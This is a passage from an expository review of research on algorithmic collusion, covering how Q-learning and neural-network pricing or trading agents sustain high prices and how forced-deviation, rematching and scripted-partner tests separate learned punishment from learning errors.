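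This explanation fits the agents' similar responses to disturbances of different sizes and directions, but it doesn't quite fit the prices. After cuts from 1.78, the rivals in Calvano and colleagues' experiments went to 1.54 on average, one step below 1.58 on the price list. After increases, the rivals in the audit went one step lower still. Leftovers from early training may explain much of the fall, but the agents must have learned something more about these states.

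### One basin of attraction

Deterministic play explains the recovery more simply than forgiveness does. When two Q-learners have frozen policies and one period of memory, last period's two prices determine the next two. There are only 225 possible pairs of prices, so some pair must occur again after at most 225 periods, and the same sequence of prices then follows it again. Every path therefore ends in a cycle, which can be a single pair of prices repeated every period.

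By this argument, the agents must end up in a cycle, but not necessarily the one they were in before the deviation. A pair of policies can have several cycles, each with its own basin of attraction, the set of states that lead to it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed the paths from all 225 states for each of their pairs. In 914 of 1,024 pairs (89 per cent), a single basin covered every state, so the pair would return to its old prices after any disturbance.

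To find out whether this came from training, the researchers compared the trained pairs with pairs whose Q-tables they had filled with random numbers:

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cycles | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Average share of states in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Trials that returned to the old prices or cycle | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average number of periods to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
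| Returns that ended at a price index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

The random tables' results are close to the theoretical values. If each state leads to a randomly chosen state, 225 states have 3.3 cycles on average, and two randomly chosen states share a basin about two-thirds of the time. A return to the old price is therefore weak evidence of anything, because untrained agents usually return too. But only about 8 per cent of pairs of random tables should have a single basin, so training must have produced nearly all of the single basins in the audit.

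The comparison also gives the collusion interpretation some support that the researchers do not discuss. Nine of the 15 listed prices are below 1.78, so a rival with a random table that had settled at 1.78 would charge a lower price after the deviation only 60 per cent of the time. The trained rivals did so in 99 per cent of pairs. Because the fall is much less common among untrained agents, it needs to be explained by what the agents learned, unlike the return.

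Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that returning from anywhere, for any reason, is what a basin does and not what a trigger rule does. Calvano and colleagues had already reported that 92 per cent of their own pairs returned from every state, but they read it as agents restarting cooperation after a punishment. The two-price market shows that the number of basins cannot settle which reading is right. The table lists the prices that follow each pair of prices under three pairs of strategies, with firm 1's price given first:

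| Last period's prices | Both play win-stay lose-shift | den Boer and colleagues' counterexample | Both play grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High, high | High, high | High, high |
| Low, high | Low, low | Low, low | Low, low |
| High, low | Low, low | High, high | Low, low |
| Low, low | High, high | High, high | Low, low |
| Number of basins | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Who gains by undercutting (δ = 0.95) | Nobody | Firm 2 | Nobody |

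Win-stay lose-shift deters both firms from deviating and the counterexample deters only one, but both have a single basin. Grim trigger has two basins because it never forgives. The number of basins can therefore show whether a pair of strategies always forgives, but not whether it enforces collusion. The rule with prices of 1.54 and 1.78 in the standard market would also have one basin, containing all 225 states.

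Whether a deviation is profitable depends on the prices along the way back. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) uses these prices to identify punishment. The study maps the learned policies in markets with four prices and finds a single resting point at a high price and a central state with very low prices. Almost every deviation leads to a price cut before play returns to the high price, which the study interprets as a learned reward–punishment scheme. This structure is missing in one of the set-ups, so learning does not produce it automatically. But the map alone does not show that the low prices reduce the deviator's profit enough to deter deviation, or that a longer planned deviation could not avoid them.

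*Learning to Charge More* (2025), a theoretical analysis of Q-learning, gives conditions under which agents learn a similar price path as a strategy. After any unilateral deviation, upward or downward, they return to the Nash price and then raise their prices step by step to the collusive level. The low price works as a threat. These conditions are sufficient, but the analysis does not establish that the agents in the simulations satisfy them. Those agents' average punishment price is also above the Nash price.

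Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote punishment rules by hand for the same table. Their forgiving rule answers any price below a threshold with the Nash price. On a chart of prices by state, this rule forms clean bands, while the learned policies look like random speckles. The table can therefore represent a simple threshold rule, but the agents did not learn one.

The clean bands are not a good standard for enforcement, however. The researchers ran the forgiving rule against a scripted rival that returns to the high price by itself. Two copies of the rule would not recover from an undercut, but would alternate forever between the high price and the Nash price, as two tit-for-tat players do. A trained pair's speckled policies do restore the high price for both firms, because the two agents learned them together.

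The argument from a limited number of states applies only to agents like these. If prices can take any value, a pair of agents can drift or cycle without ever returning to exactly the same state. Frick's agents are neural networks that set continuous prices, so a limited number of states cannot explain the punishment and return that he found in every run where the deviation was unprofitable.

### Whether overshooting rules out a mechanical return

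Calvano and colleagues cite overshooting as evidence against the view that prices return mechanically to a resting point, since a forced cut from 1.78 to only 1.74 sends both prices down to around 1.55. Overshooting does rule out systems in which each agent simply closes part of the gap to its usual price in every period. If each agent closed half of the gap, the deviator would go from 1.74 to 1.76 and then 1.77, and the rival would not move at all. But a fixed pair of policies with a single basin is also mechanical in a sense, and it can overshoot. Each period brings play one step closer to the resting point, but prices can move further from their old level on the way. For example, the state with prices of 1.74 and 1.78 might be six steps from the resting point, and the state with both prices near 1.55 only five.

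Even random tables can overshoot. Eight of the 15 listed prices are below 1.74, so if both agents charge a random price in the period after the cut, both prices are below 1.74 in 28 per cent of cases. A single overshooting path is therefore unremarkable. The strong average pattern in Calvano and colleagues' data shows that training gave the agents low-price replies to small disturbances, but it doesn't show that those replies keep the price high.

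Price increases show the problem with the overshooting argument. After one firm is forced to raise its price to 1.925, its rival's price falls below its old level of 1.78, to about 1.51. By that argument, this drop would also count as punishment, even though the firm that raised its price had already lost money by doing so.

### Memory, patience and spurious collusion

The case for collusion also rests on the placebo agents without memory or patience, which mostly had low profit gains in the 2020 experiments. The 2023 paper repeats the comparison in a market where it is easier to tell high prices with enforcement from high prices without it.

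The paper distinguishes genuine collusion, in which agents keep prices high because they anticipate retaliation, from spurious collusion, in which they are merely missing opportunities to earn more. In its model, two firms sell identical products at a unit cost of 1, choosing from 15 prices, and customers pay at most 2. If the firms cannot remember the past, or care only about current profit, the equilibrium price is the lowest listed price above cost, about 1.07. Any higher price under those conditions must be spurious collusion.

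Calvano and colleagues compared two ways of exploring. With random exploration, agents try random prices with a probability that fades over time, as in their earlier work. With optimistic initialisation, every cell of the table starts with a value higher than the agent could ever earn. Each price the agent tries earns less than its estimate, so the estimate falls and the agent moves on to another price. This exploration involves no random choices and ends once the estimates have fallen to realistic levels.

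The results, averaged over 1,000 simulations for each setting, differed sharply:

| Agents | Random exploration | Optimistic initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Almost always about 1.07, never more than one step higher | Well above cost |
| One-period memory, δ near 0 | Competitive prices | High prices |
| One-period memory, high δ | More than 80% of monopoly profit | Not decisive, because genuine collusion is possible |

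The researchers then forced deviations. Patient agents with random exploration punished them, while memoryless or short-sighted agents with optimistic initialisation did not, although both groups had reached high prices. The deviation test agreed with the other evidence in this market, which is the best support for using it to distinguish the two kinds of collusion. Any other mechanism that explained the apparent punishment would have to appear only when agents have memory and are patient.

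Comparing agents with and without memory does not fully isolate the effect of punishment, because removing memory also makes an agent's task easier. Its table shrinks from 3,375 cells to 15, so the same amount of exploration gives each cell 225 times as many visits. Memoryless agents might therefore price competitively because they have learned better rather than because they cannot punish. A stricter placebo would keep the 225 states but make them useless for punishment, for example by showing each agent a random number instead of last period's prices. In the 2020 experiments, however, larger tables generally went with lower profit gains, so poor learning alone does not seem to raise prices.

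Lambin disputes the control, reporting that memoryless agents also reach supracompetitive prices in the standard market. He takes this as a refutation of genuine collusion. Calvano and colleagues had also found in 2020 that memoryless agents priced above the competitive level, but by barely more than the gaps between the listed prices would produce. An excess that small could not explain a profit gain of 0.85 among agents with memory. If memoryless agents came close to that gain, the threat of punishment would not be needed to explain it.

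Even if the controls are accepted, they show only that high prices depend on memory and patience, not that the resulting punishments deter every deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not deny that retaliation may help to stabilise prices against simple undercuts. In the 2023 paper's terms, they call the deterrence genuine for a one-period price cut, because the rival's response makes it unprofitable, and spurious for the best available plan, which would be profitable but has never been discovered by the agents.

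## When no punishment appears

If a rival appears to keep its price unchanged after a forced undercut, the high price may result from how the agents learned rather than from any threat of punishment. Or the rival may punish some deviations, but this one was too small or too hard to detect, or the data were too noisy to show the response. The deviator's profit is not enough to tell these explanations apart, because a deviation that goes unnoticed is as profitable as one that no rival would punish.

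### Cooperation from correlated errors

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study agents that cannot punish, because they remember nothing about earlier periods. Each agent keeps one estimate per action, usually picks the action with the higher estimate, and picks at random with a small probability that never fades. The agents play a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting pays more whatever the other agent does, but both earn more if both cooperate. For illustration, let each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Play then goes through a cycle:

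1. While both agents cooperate, their estimates for cooperating stay near 3. Now and then one of them defects at random and earns 4, so its estimate for defecting rises.
2. Once that estimate passes 3, the agent defects regularly. The other agent now earns nothing from cooperating, its estimate for cooperating falls, and it soon defects too.
3. Both agents earn 1, and their estimates for defecting fall. Their estimates for cooperating barely change, because they rarely cooperate.
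4. When cooperating looks better again, the agents try it. If only one does, it earns 0 and goes back to defecting. If both do so in the same period, each earns 3 and the cycle starts again.

The third step depends on how slowly an agent corrects its estimate for an action it seldom takes. With a learning rate of 0.1, four periods of joint defection lower the estimate for defecting from 3 to 2.3. An agent that picks at random 5 per cent of the time has about a 10 per cent chance of trying cooperation in those four periods, so its estimate for cooperating usually stays too high, at the level it reached when both agents cooperated.

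Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents explore independently, but their errors are correlated because each agent's payoff depends on both actions. They cooperate most of the time but never permanently. The effect disappears if the agents correct all their estimates at the same speed. In the example, defecting always pays 1 more than cooperating, so an agent that corrected both estimates at the same speed would learn to defect.

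The mechanism works only if agents keep exploring. *Learned Collusion* (2023) points out that agents without memory are ineffective at supporting collusion when experimentation fades. This fits the low profit gains of Calvano and colleagues' memoryless agents, whose exploration faded.

If the experimenter freezes these agents' policies before forcing one to defect, the other will not respond, because its policy cannot react to past moves. If the agents keep learning, a single forced defection lowers the other agent's estimate of the value of cooperating from 3 to 2.7. That changes its behaviour only if its estimate for defecting lies between 2.7 and 3. In most tests nothing would happen, but occasionally the agent would start defecting, which would look like punishment. Play without forced deviations can also mislead, because sometimes one agent defects, the other soon does the same, and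 both then return to cooperation.

### Prices that agents never learn to undercut

Prices can also settle permanently at a high level because the agents misjudge what undercutting would earn. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) compares two learning methods in a market where customers buy one unit in total from the cheaper of two firms, as long as the price is at most 10. Each unit costs 2 to produce. The agents care only about current profit. With asynchronous learning, an agent updates only its estimate for the price it charged. With synchronous learning, it also works out what every other price would have earned against its rival's price.

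If both firms charge 8, they share the customers and earn 3 each. A firm that cut its price to 7.9 would earn 5.9. A synchronous learner calculates this and undercuts, its rival does the same, and the price falls to just above cost. An asynchronous learner updates its estimate for 7.9 only when it charges that price. If its rival was cheaper the last time it did so, it sold nothing, and its estimate is too low. Both firms keep charging 8 as long as their estimates for all other prices are below 3. Each further period at 8 confirms the estimate of 3 and leaves the other estimates unchanged.

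In Asker and colleagues' simulations, asynchronous learners settled on prices far above cost. Letting the agents explore at random for twice as long as they had originally needed to converge lowered prices only to a limited extent. Building in the knowledge that demand falls as price rises worked much better. For instance, an agent that sold nothing at a price of 8 would have sold nothing at 9 either, so it can correct a high estimate for 9 without trying it. With five firms, prices showed little tendency to settle above the competitive level.

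Asker and colleagues also tested agents that value the future and remember the last period's prices. Synchronous learners of this kind also charged more than the competitive price, though significantly less than asynchronous ones. The threat of lower future profits explained part of the excess. But after comparing these agents with ones that could not react to past prices, the researchers concluded that a significant part of the excess had nothing to do with punishment. So even when a rival does punish, punishment may explain only part of the excess.

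*Learning to Charge More* gives conditions under which Q-learners with one period of memory become stuck at a high price. Roughly, when exploration ends, their estimates for other prices must be low enough, compared with the profit from the high price, that they never try those prices again. The simplest case starts with a Q-table full of zeros. Suppose both firms in the standard market happen to charge the monopoly price of 1.925 in two successive periods. In the second period, each firm earns 0.338 and raises its estimate for repeating that price from 0 to 0.15 × 0.338, or about 0.05. The estimates for all other prices in that row are still 0, so if exploration stops now, both firms will charge 1.925 forever.

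Neither firm has threatened the other, and neither has learned what undercutting would earn. The same argument works for any profitable price, including the competitive one, so chance decides the price at which the firms get stuck. The paper compares this to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which beliefs are correct about what happens on the equilibrium path but may be wrong about everything else.

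The paper proves that agents reach this state with positive probability. Its lower bound on that probability comes from a single sequence of events, in which every firm charges the same price throughout exploration. When all estimates are still zero, two firms with 15 prices each have only a 1 in 225 chance of both choosing a particular price, and each further period of exploration lowers the bound. The proof therefore shows that agents can get stuck, but when they explore for hundreds of thousands of periods, the bound is too small to indicate how often this happens.

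If one agent in such a pair is forced to undercut, the rival may still change its price. The undercut leads to a state whose row in the rival's table of learned values may still contain only zeros. If it does, the rival's next price depends on how its program breaks ties, so the rival could cut its price without having learned to punish.

According to *Learning to Charge More*, Abada and Lambin (2023) also attribute seemingly collusive outcomes to poor exploration rather than to sophisticated algorithms. If poor exploration were the only cause, more exploration should lower prices. Asker and colleagues found a limited effect of this kind, but in Calvano and colleagues' work, groups of three firms became more profitable when they explored longer and learned more slowly. Poor exploration is therefore a better explanation for agents that ignore an undercut than for high prices in general.

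### Noise that discourages large orders

A learning error can also look like collusion in financial markets. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies Q-learning traders who know what an asset is worth. Other traders place random orders, and a market maker who sees only the total order sets the price. An informed trader who orders x units of an asset worth v at price p earns (v − p)x. Large orders push the price towards v, so the informed traders would earn more if they all traded less. A cartel in this market therefore keeps its orders small, and a member cheats by placing larger ones.

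Tran and Yu report that Dou, Goldstein and Ji find trigger strategies when the random orders are small and an over-pruning bias otherwise. Traders using a trigger strategy hold back until the price suggests that somebody has traded heavily, and then trade heavily themselves. This requires an informative price, and the price is informative only when the random orders are small.

The over-pruning bias can arise without strategic behavior. When a random order moves the price against a trader, the trader loses twice as much if its own order was twice as large, so profits from large orders vary more. After an unlucky result, the trader's estimate for a large order may fall below its estimate for a smaller one. The trader then stops placing the large order, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. A lucky result has a temporary effect, because the trader keeps placing the order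 until its estimate comes back down. Over time the trader abandons large orders that would have been profitable and ends up trading about as cautiously as a cartel member.

Tran and Yu ran forced deviations on traders of this kind. They measured each trader's intensity, which is its order per unit of the asset's value. With two traders, the competitive intensity is about 0.7 each and the cartel intensity is about 0.5. Across 600 simulated markets, patient Q-learners moved 86 per cent of the way from the competitive intensity to the cartel intensity. When Tran and Yu forced one trader to play its best response, its rival's intensity changed by 0.000 ± 0.003, and the deviation gained 23 per cent of a period's Nash profit. Impatience does not explain the lack of punishment, because these traders used a discount factor of 0.95, and grim trigger would sustain the cartel at anything above about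 0.53 if traders could see deviations.

Further experiments support the pruning explanation. Traders that ignored the future, and so could not be deterred by punishment, traded even less than a cartel would. A single trader with no rivals also traded too little. The undertrading disappeared when traders used each result to work out what their other possible orders would have earned.

When the random orders were small, patient traders responded to a deviation by raising their intensity by 0.41 ± 0.15, while short-sighted traders did not respond. This is what a trigger strategy predicts. But the deviator still gained about 1 per cent of a period's Nash profit, so the response did not enforce the outcome. Tran and Yu's results therefore support the distinction between the two mechanisms better than they support collusion through effective threats.

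### Deviations too small to provoke a response

Some punishers ignore small deviations. Tran and Yu instructed language-model traders to keep to a cartel intensity of 0.53 and to punish a rival whose order exceeded the agreed amount by more than 0.1. The most profitable deviation exceeds that amount by 0.27 times the asset's value, which is only 0.16 when the value is 0.60, just over the tolerance. The traders responded weakly to this deviation (0.10 ± 0.08), and it was still profitable. A much larger forced order drew a stronger response (0.19 ± 0.11), and the deviator lost heavily.

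The larger order can lose money even if nobody responds, because it moves the price so far that the deviator hurts itself. When Tran and Yu gave the same instructions to a larger language model, the large deviation lost almost as much, although the measured response to it was only 0.04 ± 0.07. A large deviation is evidence of enforcement only if it provokes a response as well as losing money.

Pricing agents, too, can respond only to deviations above a certain size. One pair of trained language models in Tran and Yu's study ignored a 2 per cent price cut but reacted to cuts of 5 per cent or more. A rival may also wait before it punishes, so in the trading market Tran and Yu measured both the first response and the total over six periods. Language models not told to punish still showed no response on average (−0.001 ± 0.002), while those told to punish scored 0.70.

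### Rivals who cannot see the deviation

Traders can punish a rival's deviation only if they can detect it. In the trading market, a trader who sees only the total of all orders cannot tell a rival's aggressive order from a burst of random orders. If two traders are trading at the cartel's intensity and one switches to its best deviation, the total rises by only about a quarter of the random orders' standard deviation for each unit of the asset's value.

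This explains why the language model that Tran and Yu told to punish suspicious totals showed no detectable response to a real deviation. It was told to order 0.35 times the value V, but to order V if the last total had exceeded 0.7V + 1.0 (for positive V). Two traders who keep the agreement order 0.7V between them, so the punishment rule applies only when the random orders exceed 1.0, their standard deviation, which happens 16 per cent of the time. A deviator playing its best response orders about 0.89V, which raises the chance to about 33 per cent, averaged over the possible values.

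Even a trader that followed its instructions perfectly would therefore punish only 17 percentage points more often after a deviation than without one. Punishing raises its intensity by 0.65, from 0.35 to 1, so its average response would be 0.17 × 0.65, or about 0.11. The actual model followed its instructions less closely. When it could see its rival's orders, its response was 0.34, about half the 0.65 required. Half of 0.11 is about 0.06, which is the response Tran and Yu measured when the model saw only the total.

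With a margin of error of 0.08, however, the test could easily miss such a weak response. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80 per cent power, which requires an effect about 1.4 times as large as the margin of error, or 0.11 here. For a response of 0.06, the power was only about 30 per cent, so the test would miss most agents that punish this weakly.

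A test that finds no punishment is convincing when its margin of error rules out the response a punisher would give. Tran and Yu ran 24 tests on uninstructed language models that could see each other's orders, and 19 of the tests ruled out a response as strong as that of models instructed to punish. The Q-learning traders could not distinguish their rival's order from the random ones, so any trigger they learned would also have been unreliable. But their test had a margin of error of 0.003, so it would have detected even a response as weak as the instructed model's 0.06.

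### Price wars without a deviation

Agents with imperfect information can still learn to punish, but they must sometimes punish when nobody has deviated. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two Q-learners choose how much to produce while demand varies at random. The price is d minus the firms' total output, where d is 290 or 310 with equal probability, and production costs nothing. The competitive output is 100 per firm and the collusive output is 75. Each firm remembers only the last price.

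When both firms produce 75, the price is 160 if demand is high and 140 if it is low. If one firm expands to 95 when demand is high, the price is also 140. A firm that sees only the price must therefore respond to a deviation and to low demand in the same way. If it never punished after a price of 140, its rival could deviate without being punished whenever demand was high.

Green and Porter (1984), whose model the study adapts, considered a strategy in which firms start a temporary price war whenever the price falls below a threshold. An agent that remembers only one period cannot follow this strategy, because the price war keeps the price below the threshold and the agent would never stop. The trained agents instead produced more, on average, the lower the last price was. After a deviation, their extra output keeps the price low, but not as low as in the period before, so they punish less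 each period until output returns to its old level.

When the researchers forced one firm to expand, its rival punished it more harshly if demand was low. Expanding output to 95 then lowers the price to 120, which low demand alone could not have done. Testing only when demand is high would therefore underestimate the punishment. Calvano and colleagues held demand constant during each test. If demand had kept changing, they would have needed to compare each test with a run that had the same demand shocks but no forced expansion, because price wars break out in those runs too.

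The lack of information reduced collusion without preventing it:

| What the firms observe | Profit gain, constant demand | Profit gain, two demand levels | Profit gain, five demand levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both outputs | 84% | 80% | 84% |
| Only the price | 90% | 76% | 72% |

In the market with five demand levels (d from 250 to 350), the agents hardly reacted to price changes as long as the price stayed fairly high, and only larger falls led to a temporary price war. A small forced deviation in this market would therefore produce little or no response, even though the agents punish large ones.

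These firms choose quantities, and a firm's most profitable output falls when a rival produces more. The agents increased their output instead, which is harder to mistake for the pursuit of current profit than a price cut would be. But they started well below their most profitable output, so the increase could still have raised their current profit. The study also plots outputs after the deviation rather than the deviator's profit, so it is unclear whether the punishment was strong enough to deter the deviation.

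### Several rivals with different responses

With more than two firms, one rival may ignore a deviation that others punish. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulate four generators that sell power through a network with limited capacity. Each generator is a neural-network agent that chooses how steeply its asking price rises with its output. It observes its own sales, its own profit, and the prices across the network, but not the other generators' bids.

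The researchers trained agents in 18 versions of the market and selected three for forced deviations. They made the deviator choose its most profitable bid against the others' latest bids for a series of periods, rather than make a single cut. This gives slow or cautious rivals more time to respond.

| Scenario | Response of the other three generators | Effect on the deviator |
|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | All lowered their bids, then returned towards the old ones | Its deviation became less profitable |
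| Low demand, moderate cost differences | Two reacted strongly and one hardly at all | The two were enough to penalise it |
| Medium demand, large cost differences | No comparable reduction | It kept its gain |

The generator that hardly reacted in the second scenario had joined the punishment in the first, where its costs were the same. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest that it could leave the punishing to the other two, because the change in their costs had made them better able to replace its capacity. An experimenter who watched only this generator would have concluded that nobody enforced the outcome. When a deviator has several rivals, its loss is therefore more informative than any one rival's response.

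Seredyński and Tsaousoglou also retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no concern for the future. They had expected lower bids, but the bids did not fall systematically. Only the punishments disappeared, which is inevitable when agents can barely remember a deviation. The researchers count this as support for collusion in the two low-demand scenarios, but it also suggests that much of the high bidding there did not depend on punishment. They attribute that bidding to network limits, which leave some customers with few alternative suppliers.

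They explain the third scenario entirely by this "structural market power". It can raise prices above marginal cost, the benchmark the study uses, even when every firm maximises only its current profit. But if the generators had been doing that, the deviator could not have gained by changing its bid while the others kept theirs. It did gain, so it had also missed a profitable opportunity during training, much like Asker and colleagues' asynchronous learners. The deviator was also a different generator from the one in the first scenario, so higher demand may not be the only reason the others did not respond.

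## Tests with rematched, scripted and replaced partners

A trained agent that answers an undercut with a low price may be following a rule it would apply to any competitor, or its reply may work only in combination with its training partner's prices. The difference matters because a program that a firm trains in a simulation will meet other firms' programs in the market.

Forced deviations within the original pair cannot settle whether agents enforce cooperation or collusion by punishment, however many an experimenter runs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that these tests examine each policy only in the situations that its own training partner produces. They borrow a distinction from laboratory economics, where people play a repeated game either with one fixed partner or with strangers. To find out how much of an agent's behavior persists with other partners, the experimenter has to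 pair it with one it did not train with.

Even then, the result needs careful reading, as an invented example shows. Suppose two pairs train separately and both settle at 1.78. Pair A enforces that price by answering any disturbance with 1.54 until both agents have charged it, and pair B does the same with 1.58. Now match one agent from each pair:

| Last period's prices | Agent from pair A charges | Agent from pair B charges |
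|---|---|---|
| 1.78 and 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 1.54 and 1.54 | 1.78 | 1.58 |
| 1.58 and 1.58 | 1.54 | 1.78 |
| Anything else | 1.54 | 1.58 |

If both agents start at 1.78, they stay there. From any of the other 224 states, one agent ends up charging 1.54 and the other 1.58 permanently, a price index of about 0.2. Both agents still punish, but they have no common signal for ending the punishment. A breakdown after rematching therefore shows that coordination is specific to the pair, but not that the original agents failed to enforce their price.

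### Rematching with learning on

Calvano and colleagues paired agents that had finished training with agents from other sessions and let them go on learning, with exploration switched off. They wanted to know whether firms could train pricing programs offline and have them collude from their first day of use. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned by playing itself and could use almost everything it had learned against human opponents, because Go is a game of pure conflict. Pricing agents, however, have to coordinate, and different pairs may learn to do so in different ways.

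The average profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent. More than half of that 20 per cent can come from the price list alone, so little of the collusion was left. Profits then rose again, and the agents' behaviour settled in less than a tenth of the original learning time, at a profit gain somewhat below the original level. Switching exploration back on restored that level.

The researchers take the quick recovery as a sign that offline training may be of some use after all. But in the original sessions, policies could not settle until random exploration had faded. The rematched agents did not explore at all, so they would probably have settled sooner even without their earlier training. A comparison with untrained agents that do not explore would show how much the old Q-tables contributed. The recovery in profits also does not show whether the new pairs punish undercutting.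 Testing that would require forcing another deviation after they had settled.

### Rematching frozen policies

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, switched learning off after training to isolate what the agents had already learned. They trained agents in eight versions of the logit duopoly, with unit costs from 1.0 to 1.7 and 20 possible prices. Product quality rises with cost, so the Nash and monopoly profits are the same in every version and only the prices differ. In training, the average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.87, and a forced cut to the Nash price led to the familiar price war and gradual recovery.

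The researchers then matched agents from runs that differed only in their random seed. Average profits fell to about the Nash level and stayed there when play had time to settle. If the new competitor also had a different cost, the profit gain fell by 72 per cent on average. Most of the remaining gain went to the lower-cost firm.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the test on the pairs from their audit, in Calvano and colleagues' original market. Across 2,000 random matchings, each averaged over all 225 starting states, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. An index of 0.134 corresponds to a price of about 1.53, and two firms charging that price would have a profit gain of about 0.22, close to the low point in the 2020 experiment. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, report a similar fall in the profit gain, from 0.65 to 0.14, for 500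 rematched pairs.

Disagreement about the high price does not explain the breakdown, because the index was still only 0.138 when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents from pairs that had settled at the same price. In the invented example, too, the agents have the same high price, 1.78, but different ways of returning to it. Eschenbaum and colleagues show real cases of agents matched from two pairs with the same high price. They report several resting points for the new pairs, none of them the old price. This can't be strictly right for frozen policies, because each agent still charges the old price if both charged it in the last period. Presumably few or no other states lead to that price.

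The strategy graphs also suggest that changing partners removes the path back to the resting point. Eschenbaum and Meylahn find an average of 1.3 resting points or cycles per trained pair and 2.4 per rematched pair. In the typical graph for the trained pairs with the highest profits, 223 of the 224 states outside the resting point lead back to it through a single state. Across trained and rematched pairs combined, profits were higher when more of the return paths ran through one state (correlation 0.69).

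Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that collusion in this market is a convention within a particular pair rather than a strategy of the individual agent. The evidence for pair-specific coordination is strong, but pair-specific strategies can still enforce a price within the pair. Eschenbaum and colleagues note that many different strategies can support the same high price in a repeated game. The theory does not require strategies from different equilibria to be compatible. The audit also found profitable multi-period deviations within the original pairs, which are better evidence against enforcement than the failure of the rematched pairs.

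### Agents that see only their own price

Eschenbaum and colleagues suspected that the agents coordinated on overly specific patterns because they had so many states. They therefore let each agent see only its own last price. In the versions of the market with higher costs, these agents also reached high profits in training. Their profits barely changed when they faced new partners, and fell when they kept learning with those partners.

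The researchers call this robust collusion, but the robustness follows largely from the design. A frozen agent that sees only its own last price will go through the same sequence of prices whatever its competitor does, so a new competitor cannot change its prices. Like Courthoud's agents, it also cannot punish an undercut.

High prices that survive a change of partner can come from a rule that works against any partner or from a failure to react to partners at all. Forcing the new partner to undercut would distinguish the two. Because customers pay the high price in both cases, Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should watch for firms coordinating on how to design their programs, which might lead to high prices even if the programs never train together. A competitor with a better program could still undercut such a firm without provoking a price war.

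### Systems that keep learning

Frozen rematching describes what happens just after firms put trained programs into a market. If the programs keep learning, the result may not last. Eschenbaum and Meylahn warn that a snapshot of an adaptive policy leaves out everything it learns later. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso limit their claim accordingly. A regulator who made firms swap or retrain their programs would break up existing coordination but might not prevent new coordination.

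Eschenbaum and colleagues also ran their rematched agents with learning on and exploration off. Average profits were above the Nash level from the start and eventually became relatively high again, even among firms with unequal costs. The researchers doubt that firms could wait that long. The wait depends on how often prices change. Calvano and colleagues plot the recovery over 40,000 periods, which is four weeks if firms reprice every minute and four and a half years if they reprice every hour.

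Rematching agents with learning left on comes closer to such a market, but the result depends on the learning rate and on whether the agents explore. Neither design covers a firm that retrains its program on stored data once a month, which could get a different outcome from a firm whose program updates after every sale.

### Scripted partners

An experimenter can also pair a trained agent with a partner that follows a fixed, hand-written rule, so the experimenter knows how the partner will respond to every price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used nine such partners, including a grim-trigger player. If a grim-trigger player starts from random prices, it treats them as a defection and charges the Nash price at once, so it behaves like a player that always charges the Nash price. The researchers therefore started both firms at a cooperative price and let them play for 50 periods.

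Of the 2,048 trained agents, 1,577 (77 per cent) undercut the grim-trigger player within four periods and never cooperated again. If both firms had been charging 1.78, the best undercut would earn an extra 0.032 once and then cost 0.100 in every later period, for a total loss of 29 per cent of discounted profit. The price index averaged 0.155 across all nine scripted partners. Even against a partner that always charged the monopoly price, it was only 0.22.

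The researchers conclude that the agents have no working model of their opponent. That seems right, but a frozen Q-learner could hardly have passed this test through its own ability, because it only looks up last period's prices in its table and cannot find out what kind of partner it faces. If the test starts from the constant prices on which the agent and its old partner had settled, the agent and the grim-trigger player both repeat their prices and appear to cooperate for ever. If it starts from different prices, the agent is in an unfamiliar state, where these agents usually respond with a price war, and the grim-trigger player punishes it. The 77 per cent may therefore reflect the starting prices more than how the agents respond to threats.

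This test checks whether a trained agent gives in to another player's threat. A test of whether the agent itself punishes needs a scripted partner that undercuts and then returns to the high price. To see whether a threat can change the agent's behaviour, the experimenter has to let the agent learn while it faces the threat.

### Fixed partners in social dilemmas

Researchers had already used fixed partners outside markets. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, studied games in which each player can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner, but both do better if both cooperate. In their game Coins, two players move around a five-by-five board and pick up coins, and each player is assigned one of the two coin colours. A player earns a point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour,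 the other player loses two points.

Neural-network agents trained for their own score learned to take every coin, while agents trained for the joint score took only coins of their own colour. The researchers combined the two policies into an approximate version of tit-for-tat. This agent cooperates while estimating how much its partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy. When the estimated total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy just long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained, then cooperates again.

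To test a strategy X, they matched it with a fixed cooperator C and a fixed defector D. Write S₁ for the average score of the player using the first strategy in the brackets, and S₂ for its partner's. They calculated

safety = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D)

incentive to cooperate = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D).

Safety is negative if a defector can exploit X. The incentive is positive if X's partner earns more by always cooperating than by always defecting, so it plays the role of the net gain from a deviation, with the sign reversed and the deviation made permanent. The results for Coins were:

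| Strategy | Score against itself | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Approximate tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

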